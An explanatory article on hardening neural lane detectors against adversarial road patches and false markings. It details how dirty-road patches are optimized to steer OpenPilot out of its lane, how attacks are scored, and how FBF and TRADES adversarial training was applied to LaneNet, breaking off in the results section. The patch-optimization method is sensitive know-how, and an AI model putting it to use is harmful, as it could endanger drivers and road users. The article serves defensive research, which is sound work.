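# Training lane detectors to withstand adversarial patches and false markings on the road

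## How lane detectors work and how an attack on them is scored

A lane detector is a neural network that locates the lane lines in an image of the road. Carmakers use lane detectors mainly for automated lane centering, which steers the car along the middle of its lane while a human driver stays ready to take over. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo were selling cars with some version of it by 2020.

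The network relies on how the road surface looks, so anyone who can change that surface can try to mislead it. A road patch is a bounded area of road whose appearance an attacker controls. In an optimized patch, the attacker computes the pattern to cause a chosen error, usually from the network's gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would change the output. The standard example is the dirty road patch, which passes for a grimy repair. A false marking is a fake lane line painted, stuck or projected onto the road, and is cruder than an optimized patch. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) recounts that researchers at Tencent put white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines and that Tesla's Autopilot followed them.

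One defense is to train the network to return the correct lines even when adversarial patches or false markings are in view. A lane detector trained this way is called a hardened detector. To judge whether hardening has worked, we need to know how the car turns camera images into steering, because an early error in that process does not always affect the steering.

### From camera frame to steering command

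Most attack research uses OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, because it is open source. Its dashboard camera captures 20 frames a second. Software crops each frame to the relevant stretch of road and passes a neural network an image 512 pixels wide and 256 high. The network outputs a left lane line, a right lane line and a predicted driving path, along with confidence values. Each line or path is a series of 192 points spaced one meter apart ahead of the car.

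The next step fits a curve to each row of points. OpenPilot uses a third-degree polynomial, which gives the sideways position *y* at distance *d* ahead as *y = ad³ + bd² + cd + e*. The average of the left and right curves is the desired path, which runs down the middle of the lane. OpenPilot also mixes in the network's own predicted path, weighting each line by its confidence. Suppose that 20 meters ahead the true lines lie 1.8 meters to either side of the car. If a patch pushes the detected left line out to 2.8 meters, the plain average moves half a meter to the left, and the car will steer toward that point.

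A controller then searches for the steering angle that best keeps the car on the desired path, given its speed and current steering angle. OpenPilot does this with model predictive control, which simulates the next stretch of driving and picks the best command. The last component sends steering changes to the car 100 times a second and caps each change at 0.25 degrees.

Because of that cap, one wrong frame barely moves a car. A new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, so the steering can change only five times between frames, by at most 1.25 degrees in total, even if the controller's target is 90. Sato and colleagues calculated that at 45 miles per hour this shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters. An attacker therefore has to mislead the detector over many frames in a row, and what each frame shows depends on how the earlier ones steered the car. Once the car starts to drift right,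 the camera captures more of the right side of the road, and the same patch appears from a new angle.

### Output formats

Lane detectors differ in what the network outputs before any curve fitting. This matters for training because the loss compares that output with the human labels, and an attacker must also target it.

In the segmentation format, the network gives every pixel a probability of lying on a lane line. SCNN, which Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Spatial As Deep*, produces a separate probability map for each of four lane lines. Their software takes the most probable position in every twentieth row of a map and joins these positions with cubic splines. SCNN also passes information along rows and columns inside the network, so the visible part of a line helps to fill in a hidden part. RESA is a later detector of the same type. LaneNet, from *Towards End-to-End Lane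 Detection* (2018), has two branches. One separates lane pixels from background, and the other gives each lane pixel a vector close to those of other pixels on the same line, so that a clustering step can sort the pixels into lines. Segmentation lets the network draw lines of almost any shape, but it requires a lot of computation on pixels that are mostly background.

Row-wise detectors such as UltraFast (also known as UFLD) pick one position per image row for each line. This makes them fast, with UltraFast running at over 300 frames a second, but *GFSR* (2026) notes that it is a handicap on complicated curves and where the lane layout changes. Anchor-based detectors, of which LaneATT is the usual example, start with a large set of straight candidate lines. For each candidate, the network predicts a probability and a series of sideways corrections. *LaneTCA* (2024) also counts row-wise detectors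 as anchor-based, calling them "row anchor" methods.

Other networks return the parameters of a curve directly. PolyLaneNet outputs polynomial coefficients, and BézierLaneNet outputs a cubic Bézier curve. These models are lightweight, but PolyLaneNet tends to predict straight lines because most lines in its training data are straight. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth family, which finds key points along the markings and groups them into lines.

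### Datasets and image scores

Two public datasets dominate the field. TuSimple, released for a 2017 competition, holds 6,408 annotated images of 1280 × 720 pixels, which TuSimple (2024) describes as each showing two to four clearly marked lanes. CULane is larger and harder. Pan and colleagues drew its 133,235 frames from more than 55 hours of driving in Beijing and set aside 34,680 for testing. They placed 72.3% of the material in eight difficult categories, such as crowded roads or dazzling light. Their annotators also marked lines hidden by other vehicles or erased by wear, inferring the position from the surroundings.

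TuSimple accuracy works row by row. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line, and accuracy is the share of sampled rows with a correct point. A whole line counts as found if its accuracy exceeds 0.85. From the found lines follow precision *P*, the share of predicted lines that are right, and recall *R*, the share of true lines that the detector found. The F-measure, or F1 score, combines the two:

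$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector that returns four lines on a road with five, and gets three of them right, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F-measure of 0.67.

CULane replaces the 20-pixel rule with intersection over union. The scoring software draws the predicted and true lines 30 pixels wide, then divides the area they share by the area they cover together. Pan and colleagues tried two thresholds for a match, and one version of SCNN scored 80.9 with the loose threshold of 0.3 but only 71.6 with the strict one of 0.5.

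These numbers aren't based on what driving requires. A point far down the road counts as much as one just ahead of the car, and a line two lanes over counts as much as the lines of the car's own lane. If a detector placed the left line of the car's lane 25 pixels too far left and the right line 25 pixels too far right, its accuracy would be zero, but the midpoint the car steers by would hardly move.

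### Three levels at which an attack can succeed

An attack can produce wrong pixels, wrong lane geometry, or a vehicle that leaves its lane. Wrong pixels are errors in the network's raw output, such as a high lane probability for a streak of dirt. They cause wrong geometry only if they bend or shift the fitted line, which a few stray pixels may not do. Wrong geometry moves the vehicle out of its lane only if it lasts for enough frames and no later stage corrects it.

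A driving system can sometimes correct the errors that a patch causes in its neural network. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, optimized patches against three complete driving agents in the CARLA simulator. These agents predict a route or control commands rather than lane lines, so the results are only indirect evidence about lane detectors. Two of the agents drop the network's planned route when it points too far from the next GPS target, and steer for the target instead. In some runs, the patch misled the network but the agent overrode the false steering command.

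For the vehicle itself, Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, proposed end-to-end lateral deviation:

$$\text{E2E-LD} = \max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t|$$

Here *L*ₜ is the car's sideways position at time *t*, *C*ₜ is the position of the lane center at the same place, and *T*ₑ is the length of the test, which Sato and Chen set at 20 frames, or one second. Their simulation uses each detection to steer the car, then redraws the next camera frame from the car's new position. On a straight lane with its center at zero, a car that is 0.05, 0.20, 0.48 and then 0.35 meters left of center has a deviation of 0.48 meters, the largest of these distances.

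Whether 0.48 meters takes the car out of its lane depends on the lane's width. Sato, Shen and colleagues set the limit at half the difference between lane width and car width. For a Toyota RAV4, which is 2.13 meters wide with its mirrors, the limit is 0.735 meters in a 3.6-meter highway lane and 0.285 meters in a 2.7-meter local lane. They also required the car to reach that limit within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. They measured the deviation from the path the car takes without the attack, not from the lane center.

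Image scores and driving results can rank the same detectors in opposite order. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) scored four detectors on TuSimple images and then used each one to steer a simulated car through 40 highway scenarios. The table counts an attack as successful if the car deviates more than 0.735 meters toward the side the attacker chose.

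| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, optimized patch | Accuracy, drawn line | Attack success on the car, optimized patch | Attack success on the car, drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (anchors) | 94% | 51% | 78% | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN (segmentation) | 89% | 58% | 72% | 78% | 58% |
| UltraFast (row-wise) | 87% | 36% | 58% | 75% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet (curve) | 72% | 53% | 68% | 48% | 30% |

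LaneATT kept the best accuracy when the attacker drew a false line, but it also steered the car out of position most often. PolyLaneNet, the least accurate of the four without an attack, was the hardest to divert. Part of this may be an artifact, because the images and the drives came from different datasets, and a bias toward straight lines helps on highways, which are mostly straight.

The 2022 study removes the first of these doubts, because Sato and Chen labeled 100 driving scenarios and computed both kinds of score on each. Without an attack, the four detectors deviated by nearly the same amount, 0.18 to 0.21 meters. Under attack, PolyLaneNet deviated by 0.38 meters and LaneATT by 0.72. On the unattacked drives, accuracy correlated negatively with deviation, at −0.57 to −0.65. Because a smaller deviation is better, this means image accuracy is a reasonable guide to driving on a clean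 road, although Sato and Chen took it as a sign that accuracy misleads. Their case is much stronger for the attacked drives, where the correlation shrank to between −0.27 and +0.08, so accuracy is a poor guide when there is a patch on the road.

### Augmentation and adversarial training

Augmentation means training on images altered by a fixed or random procedure that does not depend on the network's current weaknesses. A developer might paste dirt textures at random places on the road, blank out rectangles or shift the colors, without changing the lane labels. The developer could make all of these images before training starts.

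At each step of adversarial training, the software searches for the alteration that causes the current network's largest error, then trains the network on the result. Because training changes the network, that alteration may no longer be the worst one, so the software searches again at the next step. Formally, this is a min-max objective, in which the attack maximizes the error that training minimizes. The process takes a lot of computation. Sato and Chen ran 200 rounds of optimization to produce a single patch, and adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, even if each one uses fewer rounds.

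A method that uses optimized patches is still augmentation if a developer computes the patches once, against the original network, and pastes them into the training images. The developer does not update the patches as training changes the network's weaknesses.

### The numbers behind a hardening claim

Showing that training has hardened a detector requires two numbers, the attack success rate and the clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of test scenarios in which the attack reaches its stated goal, so it depends heavily on what that goal is. In the 2021 tests, the optimized patch succeeded against SCNN in 78% of scenarios when the car had to deviate toward the chosen side, and in 98% when deviation to either side counted.

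Clean accuracy is performance on images or drives with no attack present. Without it, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a detector is good, because a network that always returned the same two straight lines would be immune to every patch but useless on a bend. The size of the drop in accuracy is also not enough by itself to compare detectors. When Zhang and colleagues tested seven detectors on shadows, reflections and other natural illusions, GANet lost the most accuracy, 7.53 points, and SCNN the least, 4.05. But GANet scored 80.55% with the illusions present, well above SCNN's 69.36% without them.

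The two numbers can also move in opposite directions. After Sato and Chen trained PolyLaneNet further on ordinary footage similar to their test drives, its deviation without an attack fell from 0.20 to 0.13 meters, but its deviation under attack rose from 0.38 to 0.54 meters.

An attack's success rate also depends on whether the attack is static or adaptive. A static attack is computed against the original network and replayed unchanged on the hardened one. An adaptive attack is optimized anew against the hardened network and everything else in the defense. (Wong and colleagues use "non-adaptive" differently, for patches that the attacker cannot alter once they are in place.) Static attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is, because a patch usually works less well on any network other than the one it was made for. In Sato and Chen's 2021 tests, with an unhardened LaneATT steering,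 patches computed against LaneATT diverted the car to one side or the other in 98% of scenarios, while patches computed against UltraFast did so in 73%. A hardened detector is also a different network from the original, so a static attack may succeed less often partly because the weights changed. Only an adaptive attack can show how much protection remains when the attacker takes the defense into account.

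## How an attack patch for the road is optimized

Several later studies of lane detectors reuse the dirty road patch, which makes it the natural test for a hardened detector. Sato and colleagues treat the design of the patch as an optimization problem. Their software searches for a pattern that could pass for dirt and that sharply bends the detected lane over a whole run of camera frames.

Attacks on image classifiers have to be adapted to work on lane detectors. They lower the probability of the correct class, but a lane detector outputs curves, so the attacker needs a measure of how far a curve has bent. The attacker also has to predict how the view will change as the car drifts.

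### Simulating the drifting car

Optimizing the patch requires images of what the camera would see with the patch on the road and the car already off course. Driving the road again for every iteration would be impractical, so Sato and colleagues synthesize these images from a single drive recorded without the patch.

The software converts each recorded frame to a bird's-eye view, in which a meter of road covers the same number of pixels near the car and far from it. It pastes the patch into this view at a fixed place on the road. Then it shifts and rotates the view to match the position of the drifting car, projects the result back to the camera's perspective and crops it to the region that the network receives. In symbols, the network's input at frame *t* is

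$$X_t = \mathrm{ROI}\Big(\mathrm{BEV}^{-1}\big(T(\Lambda(V_t, P),\; S_t^a - S_t^o)\big)\Big)$$

Here *V*ₜ is the bird's-eye view of the recorded frame, *P* is the patch, and Λ pastes the patch into the view. *S*ₜᵒ is the recorded car's state (its position, heading and speed), and *S*ₜᵃ is the state of the car under attack. *T* shifts and rotates the view by the difference between the two states, BEV⁻¹ restores the camera's perspective, and ROI is the crop.

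The drift itself comes from a motion model. OpenPilot processes the synthetic frame and returns a steering angle τₜ. A kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel, then gives the next state:

$$S_{t+1}^a = \mathrm{MM}(S_t^a, \tau_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

The term εₜ is random noise in the car's sideways position and heading. It is there because no real car follows the model exactly.

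Suppose that by the tenth frame the simulated car is 0.2 meters to the left of the recorded one and points one degree further left. The software redraws the road from that position, and the patch has to keep working from the new view. Large shifts leave blank areas at the edges of the picture, but in one example, the cropped region was still complete after a shift of one meter and a turn of 10 degrees.

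### The lane-bending objective

Ideally the attacker would optimize the steering angle directly. That is difficult because OpenPilot's controller finds the angle with a numerical search, and gradients do not pass through it. Sato and colleagues use the slope of the desired path instead, since a controller that follows a bending path has to turn the wheel. Their objective is

$$f = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\sum_{d \in D_t} \rho_t'(d) + \lambda\,\lVert \Omega_t(X_t)\rVert_p\Big]$$

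where ρₜ(*d*) is the sideways position of the desired path at distance *d* ahead and ρₜ′(*d*) is its slope there. The second term penalizes visible changes to the patch area Ωₜ, and λ sets how heavily. A slope of 0.05 along the whole path means that the path moves 5 centimeters sideways per meter, so 20 meters ahead it is a full meter off.

The attacker maximizes the slopes to steer the car left and minimizes them to steer it right. Read literally, the published rule switches between left and right by flipping the sign of all of *f*, which would turn the penalty into a reward for one of the two directions. Presumably only the slopes change sign.

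The gradient must also pass through the curve fitting. Least-squares fitting has a closed formula, ξ = (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ*p*. Here *p* lists the sideways positions of a line's points, the matrix *V* (not the image *V*ₜ above) holds powers of their distances, and ξ contains the coefficients of the curve. Fitting the two lines and averaging them are matrix operations, so the software can trace how each pixel affects the slopes. Earlier frames also matter because OpenPilot's network passes 512 internal values from each frame to the next.

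This objective suits OpenPilot, whose network outputs lines as seen from above. For four detectors that output lines in the camera image, Sato and Chen replaced it with the "expected road center", an average of all detected lines weighted by their probabilities. A value of 0.5 is the middle of the image, and the attacker raises it to steer the car right or lowers it to steer the car left.

### From gradients to an allowed pattern

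Each frame has its own gradient, and the software cannot add these directly because the patch appears at a different size in each frame and later frames show only part of it. Instead, it keeps the gradient values that fall on the patch, projects them into the bird's-eye view, where they line up, and takes a weighted average. Each frame's weight is proportional to the number of patch pixels in it. For two frames with 4,000 and 12,000 patch pixels, the weights would be 0.25 and 0.75. This weighting keeps the early frames, which show the whole patch but at a small size, from dominating the result.

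The average only approximates the true gradient because the software does not differentiate through the projection. Sato and colleagues argue that the approximation is good enough, since the projection is close to linear and its scale changes little between consecutive frames.

A standard optimizer, Adam, then updates the patch. The new pattern may look nothing like dirt, so the software forces it back into a set of allowed patterns:

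- The pattern can only brighten an asphalt-colored base, which keeps it in shades of gray.
- Every part of it must stay darker than the lane lines.
- Only a set share of the pixels may change, which was half in the main tests.
- Where the patch covers a lane line, the software redraws the line on top.

The true lines therefore stay visible, and a human labeler would mark them in the same place with or without the patch. The patch does not need to touch the lines. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a short early version of this work, kept the patch between the lane lines and still drove a simulated car out of its lane within 1.3 seconds in all three scenarios tested.

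The software also blurs the patch to imitate an imperfectly focused camera. It then rebuilds all the frames with the new patch and repeats the process until the simulated car drifts far enough.

### Expectation over transformation

Attacks on other vision systems often deal with changing views through expectation over transformation, which means optimizing a patch for its average effect over many views at once:

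$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\big[\mathcal{L}(g(P))\big]$$

At each step, the software samples views *g* from a distribution *G*, for example by shifting, rotating or recoloring the patch, and averages the attack loss over them. A pattern that works only from one exact camera position therefore scores badly.

Wong and colleagues took a similar approach in the CARLA simulator. They collected images from several drives through the same place, projected the patch into each one and varied the patch's colors. *Beyond Crash* (2026) searches for the background and sensor disturbances that most weaken the current patch, rather than varying conditions purely at random, and then improves the patch against them. Both works attack complete driving systems rather than lane detectors.

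Random views are a poor substitute for the views a drifting car gets, as Sato and colleagues showed with patches optimized for a single camera frame. They used the same lane-bending objective and varied the view with random sideways shifts as far as the edge of the lane and random angle changes of up to 5.8 degrees. They repeated the optimization for each early frame that showed the whole patch, usually the first four, and kept the most successful result.

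| Patch length | Success, optimized over the simulated drive | Success, optimized over random views of one frame |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% |

A patch optimized on a single frame weakens as the car moves because the camera soon sees only part of it, at a different size and from a new angle, and the optimization did not account for that sequence of views. Sato and colleagues credit their motion model for the difference. However, their comparison changes both the number of frames and the way the views are chosen. A patch optimized over random views of the whole drive might also have outperformed the single-frame one.

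### Results on OpenPilot 0.7.0

The main evaluation used 40 ten-second clips from comma2k19, a set of recordings of a Toyota RAV4 driving between San Jose and San Francisco. Half the clips were on highways and half on local roads. Sato and colleagues attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, and computed a separate patch for each of the 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 meters wide and 24 to 36 meters long. An attack succeeded if it reached the 0.735-meter highway limit or the 0.285-meter local-road limit within 2.5 seconds.

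With the heaviest penalty on visible changes, 97.5% of attacks succeeded, and the successful ones took 0.903 seconds on average. With two lighter penalties, every attack succeeded, in an average of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds. All three averages are far below the 2.5-second limit.

The researchers synthesized the frames for these drives with the same method they used when optimizing the patches, so any flaw in the simulation could have favored the attack. Other tests reduce this concern. When the researchers added random errors that put the car an average of one meter away from the position assumed in the optimization, 95% of the attacks still succeeded. The success rate was at least 88% from each of 27 starting positions in the lane. They also ran OpenPilot 0.6.6 in a separate driving simulator, LGSVL, with patches 70 meters long, and the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

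*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reports similar results in the LGSVL simulator, where patches at several positions pushed OpenPilot 0.8 to 1.2 meters sideways. The deviation fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 meters when the system accounted for uncertainty in its lane predictions. This suggests that, besides training the detector, changing other parts of the driving system can reduce the attack's effect.

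The physical evidence is more limited, and Sato and colleagues never drove a real car over a real patch. They put a printed 1:12 model of a road and patch in front of OpenPilot's own camera. The system commanded 24.5 degrees of steering to the left, close to the planned 23.4, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The angle stayed above 20 degrees under 12 levels of indoor light. They also tested a real Toyota Camry, which hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs, but for that test they fed false lane lines directly into the software.

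The attack also depends on access to the network. Sato and colleagues optimized patches against three OpenPilot versions with different network designs and succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios on each, but a patch made for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. When Sato and Chen estimated the gradients from the detector's outputs, success toward the chosen side fell from 78% to 53% for LaneATT and from 48% to 25% for PolyLaneNet.

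The attack success rates for public detectors need some caution, because the simulated car drove less well with these detectors even without an attack. It strayed more than 0.735 meters from the human driver's path in 30% of unattacked scenarios with SCNN, 20% with LaneATT and 5% with PolyLaneNet.

### Newer versions of OpenPilot

OpenPilot 0.7.0 dates from December 2019. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes a later OpenPilot network, Supercombo, which uses a different image-processing network, EfficientNet-B2, and takes extra inputs such as traffic conventions. The high success rates from 2020 may not carry over to Supercombo.

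In a later study, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran OpenPilot 0.9.7 in a simulator. They imitated the effect of a patch, rather than optimizing one, by changing the network's predicted path curvature by 3%. With no driver or safety system to intervene, every run ended with the car out of its lane or in a collision with a vehicle beside it. A simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds prevented 48% of these accidents. This is evidence about what a successful patch would do to a newer OpenPilot, but it leaves open whether a patch would succeed. Chen and colleagues note that only some patches mislead the network badly enough to cause unsafe driving.

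*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested adversarial training in a study of OpenPilot and the object detector YOLO. The study covered road signs and the distance to the car in front, but not lane lines.

Networks that plan the car's route directly may also fail in other ways. When *Off the Rails* (2026) tested optimized patches against two such planners on a recorded drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road.

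### Five defenses without retraining

Before turning to training, it is worth asking whether simply cleaning up the image would be enough. Sato and colleagues tried five ways of altering each frame before it reaches the network:

- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.
- Bit-depth reduction, which leaves fewer shades of each color.
- Gaussian noise, which adds a small random value to each pixel.
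- Median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood.
- An autoencoder, a second network that compresses and rebuilds the image, trained on ordinary driving footage so that it might drop unfamiliar patterns.

The tests varied the strength or design of five defenses and measured both the attack success rate and the share of attack-free drives in which the car stayed in its lane. All five could reduce the attack success rate, but only at settings that also made the car leave its lane on some attack-free drives. At settings that fully preserved normal driving, 99 to 100% of attacks still succeeded.

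Sato and colleagues suggest that these methods fail because they were designed to disrupt faint pixel noise, whereas a road patch is a large, visible pattern. It is hard to blur away the patch without also blurring the lane lines. They do not describe optimizing new patches against the altered images, so the attacks were apparently static. They name adversarial training as a defense worth adapting to lane detectors, but leave it for future work.

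### What training would have to reproduce

To prepare a detector for this attack, the patches in its training data would need the following features:

- **A pattern computed from the current network.** Random dirt or a fixed collection of optimized patches would only amount to augmentation.
- **Realistic size and perspective.** The patch should lie flat on the road and can be wider than the lane and tens of meters long. Training only on small patches would leave out the most effective ones.
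- **Limited brightness and visible lane lines.** The pattern should be gray and darker than the markings, and the labels should stay the same.
- **A goal of bending the path to either side.** A patch that merely maximizes the number of wrong pixels may not steer the car anywhere.
- **Consecutive frames that respond to steering.** This is hard to do with the usual datasets. TuSimple's clips have 20 frames each, but only the last has labels, and a recorded clip does not change when the detector makes a mistake.
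- **Variation in position, angle, focus and light.** Otherwise, the detector may learn to resist a patch only under the exact conditions of its training images.

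## Adversarial training against small changes across the whole image

In *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model* (2022), Bond and Lingg of General Motors adversarially trained a lane detector against small changes across the whole camera image, not against road patches. The attacker can change every pixel, but only by up to a small limit called the perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon). Nobody could carry out this attack with paint or stickers, because it alters the sky and the other cars as well as the road. Most adversarial training still targets this attack, using methods from image classification, where a network assigns a whole picture to one class.

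Lane detectors are also vulnerable to small adversarial changes across the whole image. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) used bounded changes to make a detector report fake lanes. The fake lanes matched the attacker's targets more closely than the detector's ordinary output matched real lanes.

### The min-max objective

The min-max objective of adversarial training calls for weights that give a low average loss on the worst allowed version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as

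$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

- θ stands for the network's weights.
- *x* is an image and *y* its correct label, which for a lane detector is the set of marked lane lines.
- 𝔼 is the average over the distribution 𝒟 of images and labels. In practice this is the average over the training set.
- δ is the change to the image, with one number for each pixel and color channel.
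- 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make. Here it contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.
- *L* is the loss, which grows as the output moves away from the label.

If the loss stays low for every δ in 𝒮, no allowed change can cause a large error. The objective does not cover changes outside 𝒮.

Software cannot find the exact maximum loss for a large network, so it uses an approximation. Mądry and colleagues tested this approximation by running gradient searches from 100,000 random points around each of several small images. The searches found different changes but reached very similar losses, which suggests that one search usually comes close to the highest loss that gradient methods can find. A theorem in optimization justifies updating the weights on the altered image, but only if the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neural networks meet neither condition,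 but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

### One-step and multi-step attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), approximates the maximum in a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM brightens or darkens each pixel by the full ε, using the sign of the gradient to choose the direction that raises the loss. If the gradients at three pixels are 0.9, −0.02 and 0.3 and ε is 8 gray levels, the changes are +8, −8 and +8. Each change has little effect alone, but the network behaves almost linearly over such short distances, so the effects of all the pixels add up.

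Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π limits each pixel's total change to at most ε. With a bound of 8 gray levels and steps of 2, a pixel pushed brighter at every step reaches the limit after four steps and stays there.

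PGD is a harder test than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven-step PGD on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% of images altered by FGSM and 45.8% of those altered by 20-step PGD. When they trained with FGSM instead, at the larger bounds, the network learned to resist only the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces, and not PGD.

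PGD training needs more computation than ordinary training because each attack step requires its own backward pass through the network. With seven attack steps, each weight update takes eight backward passes instead of one.

### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made one-step training work. Their method, usually shortened to FBF, first gives every pixel a random change between −ε and ε. It then takes one gradient step, preferably of size 1.25ε, and clips the total change to the same range. Each update needs two backward passes, one for the image and one for the weights.

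The table gives their CIFAR10 results with a bound of 8/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, equivalent to eight of 255 gray levels. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| One step of ε, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
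| One step of 1.25ε, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| One step of 2ε, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

FBF matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training, and Wong, Rice and Kolter describe it as just as effective. But when they reran PGD training with the same speed improvements, it scored 4.6 points higher than FBF.

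The two zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which resistance to PGD suddenly collapses during training. Wong, Rice and Kolter suspect that the network is trained on too few kinds of change. Without a random start, for instance, almost every pixel moves by exactly ε, so changes of intermediate size never occur. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this and argues that the random start helps by making the changes smaller on average, which keeps them in the range where a single gradient step is accurate. It also found that the random start does not fully solve the problem. At a bound of 16/255, FBF reached 22.24% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. A later variant called N-FGSM keeps some resistance at larger bounds without extra computation, according to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*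 (2024).

One-step adversarial training is still used outside classification. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applied it to networks that predict the results of actions, after finding that two or three PGD steps required more computation and were not consistently better.

### The TRADES loss

FBF trains on altered images alone. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a second term:

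$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct output *f*(*x*) on the clean image. The second penalizes any difference between that output and the output on an altered image *x*′, whether or not either output is correct. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

TRADES uses PGD to find *x*′, starting from *x* plus a little random noise. The search cannot start at *x* itself because the two outputs are identical there, so their difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

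Zhang, Xing and colleagues recommend a β between 1 and 10 for classifiers. On CIFAR10, raising it from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 44.7% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.0% to 81.7%.

### Applying FBF and TRADES to a lane detector

Bond and Lingg adapted LaneNet, which has a segmentation branch that finds lane pixels and an embedding branch that groups them into lines. Each branch has its own ResNet-101, a large image-processing network. They trained the segmentation branch with cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class. They trained the embedding branch with a discriminative loss, which pulls together the vectors of pixels on the same line and pushes apart those of pixels on different lines.

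TRADES suits only the first branch. Its second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the embedding branch does not output probabilities. Bond and Lingg therefore used FBF for the whole network and added TRADES for the segmentation branch:

```
for each training image x with labels y_seg, y_inst:

    # FBF: one gradient step from a random start
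    delta = random values between -eps and eps
    g     = gradient of LOSS(x + delta) with respect to delta
    delta = clip(delta + alpha * sign(g), -eps, eps)

    # update the network on the altered image
    weights = weights - rate * gradient of LOSS(x + delta)
                               with respect to weights

LOSS(x1):
    seg, emb = network(x1)
    base = cross_entropy(seg, y_seg) + discriminative(emb, y_inst)

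    # TRADES: search for a nearby image that changes the segmentation
    x2 = x1 + 0.001 * Gaussian noise
    repeat 10 times:
        seg2 = segmentation output of network(x2)
        h    = gradient of KL(seg, seg2) with respect to x2
        x2   = x2 + (eps / 10) * sign(h)
        x2   = clip x2 to within eps of x1

    seg2 = segmentation output of network(x2)
    return base + beta * KL(seg, seg2)
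```

This is plain FBF without the TRADES lines, which make the software alter each image a second time. FBF can change a pixel's value by up to ε and TRADES can change it by up to another ε, so the second altered image may differ from the original by up to 2ε at any pixel.

The weight β needs rescaling for a lane detector. A classifier outputs one set of class probabilities per image, but this network outputs one for each cell of a 320 × 180 grid, or 57,600 in total. The KL divergence adds up over all of them. To keep the same balance between the two terms, the developer divides the classifier's weight by the number of cells:

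$$\frac{1}{320 \times 180} = \frac{1}{57{,}600} \approx 1.74\times10^{-5}$$

The recommended range of 1 to 10 therefore becomes 1.74 × 10⁻⁵ to 17.4 × 10⁻⁵. Bond and Lingg chose 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ by experiment, which corresponds to about 1.15 for a classifier. That value is near the bottom of the range, so their TRADES term was mild.

### Results on TuSimple

The study used 3,626 TuSimple images: 3,082 for training, 181 for validation and 363 for testing. The total matches the size of TuSimple's training set alone, which *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) gives as about 3,600 images.

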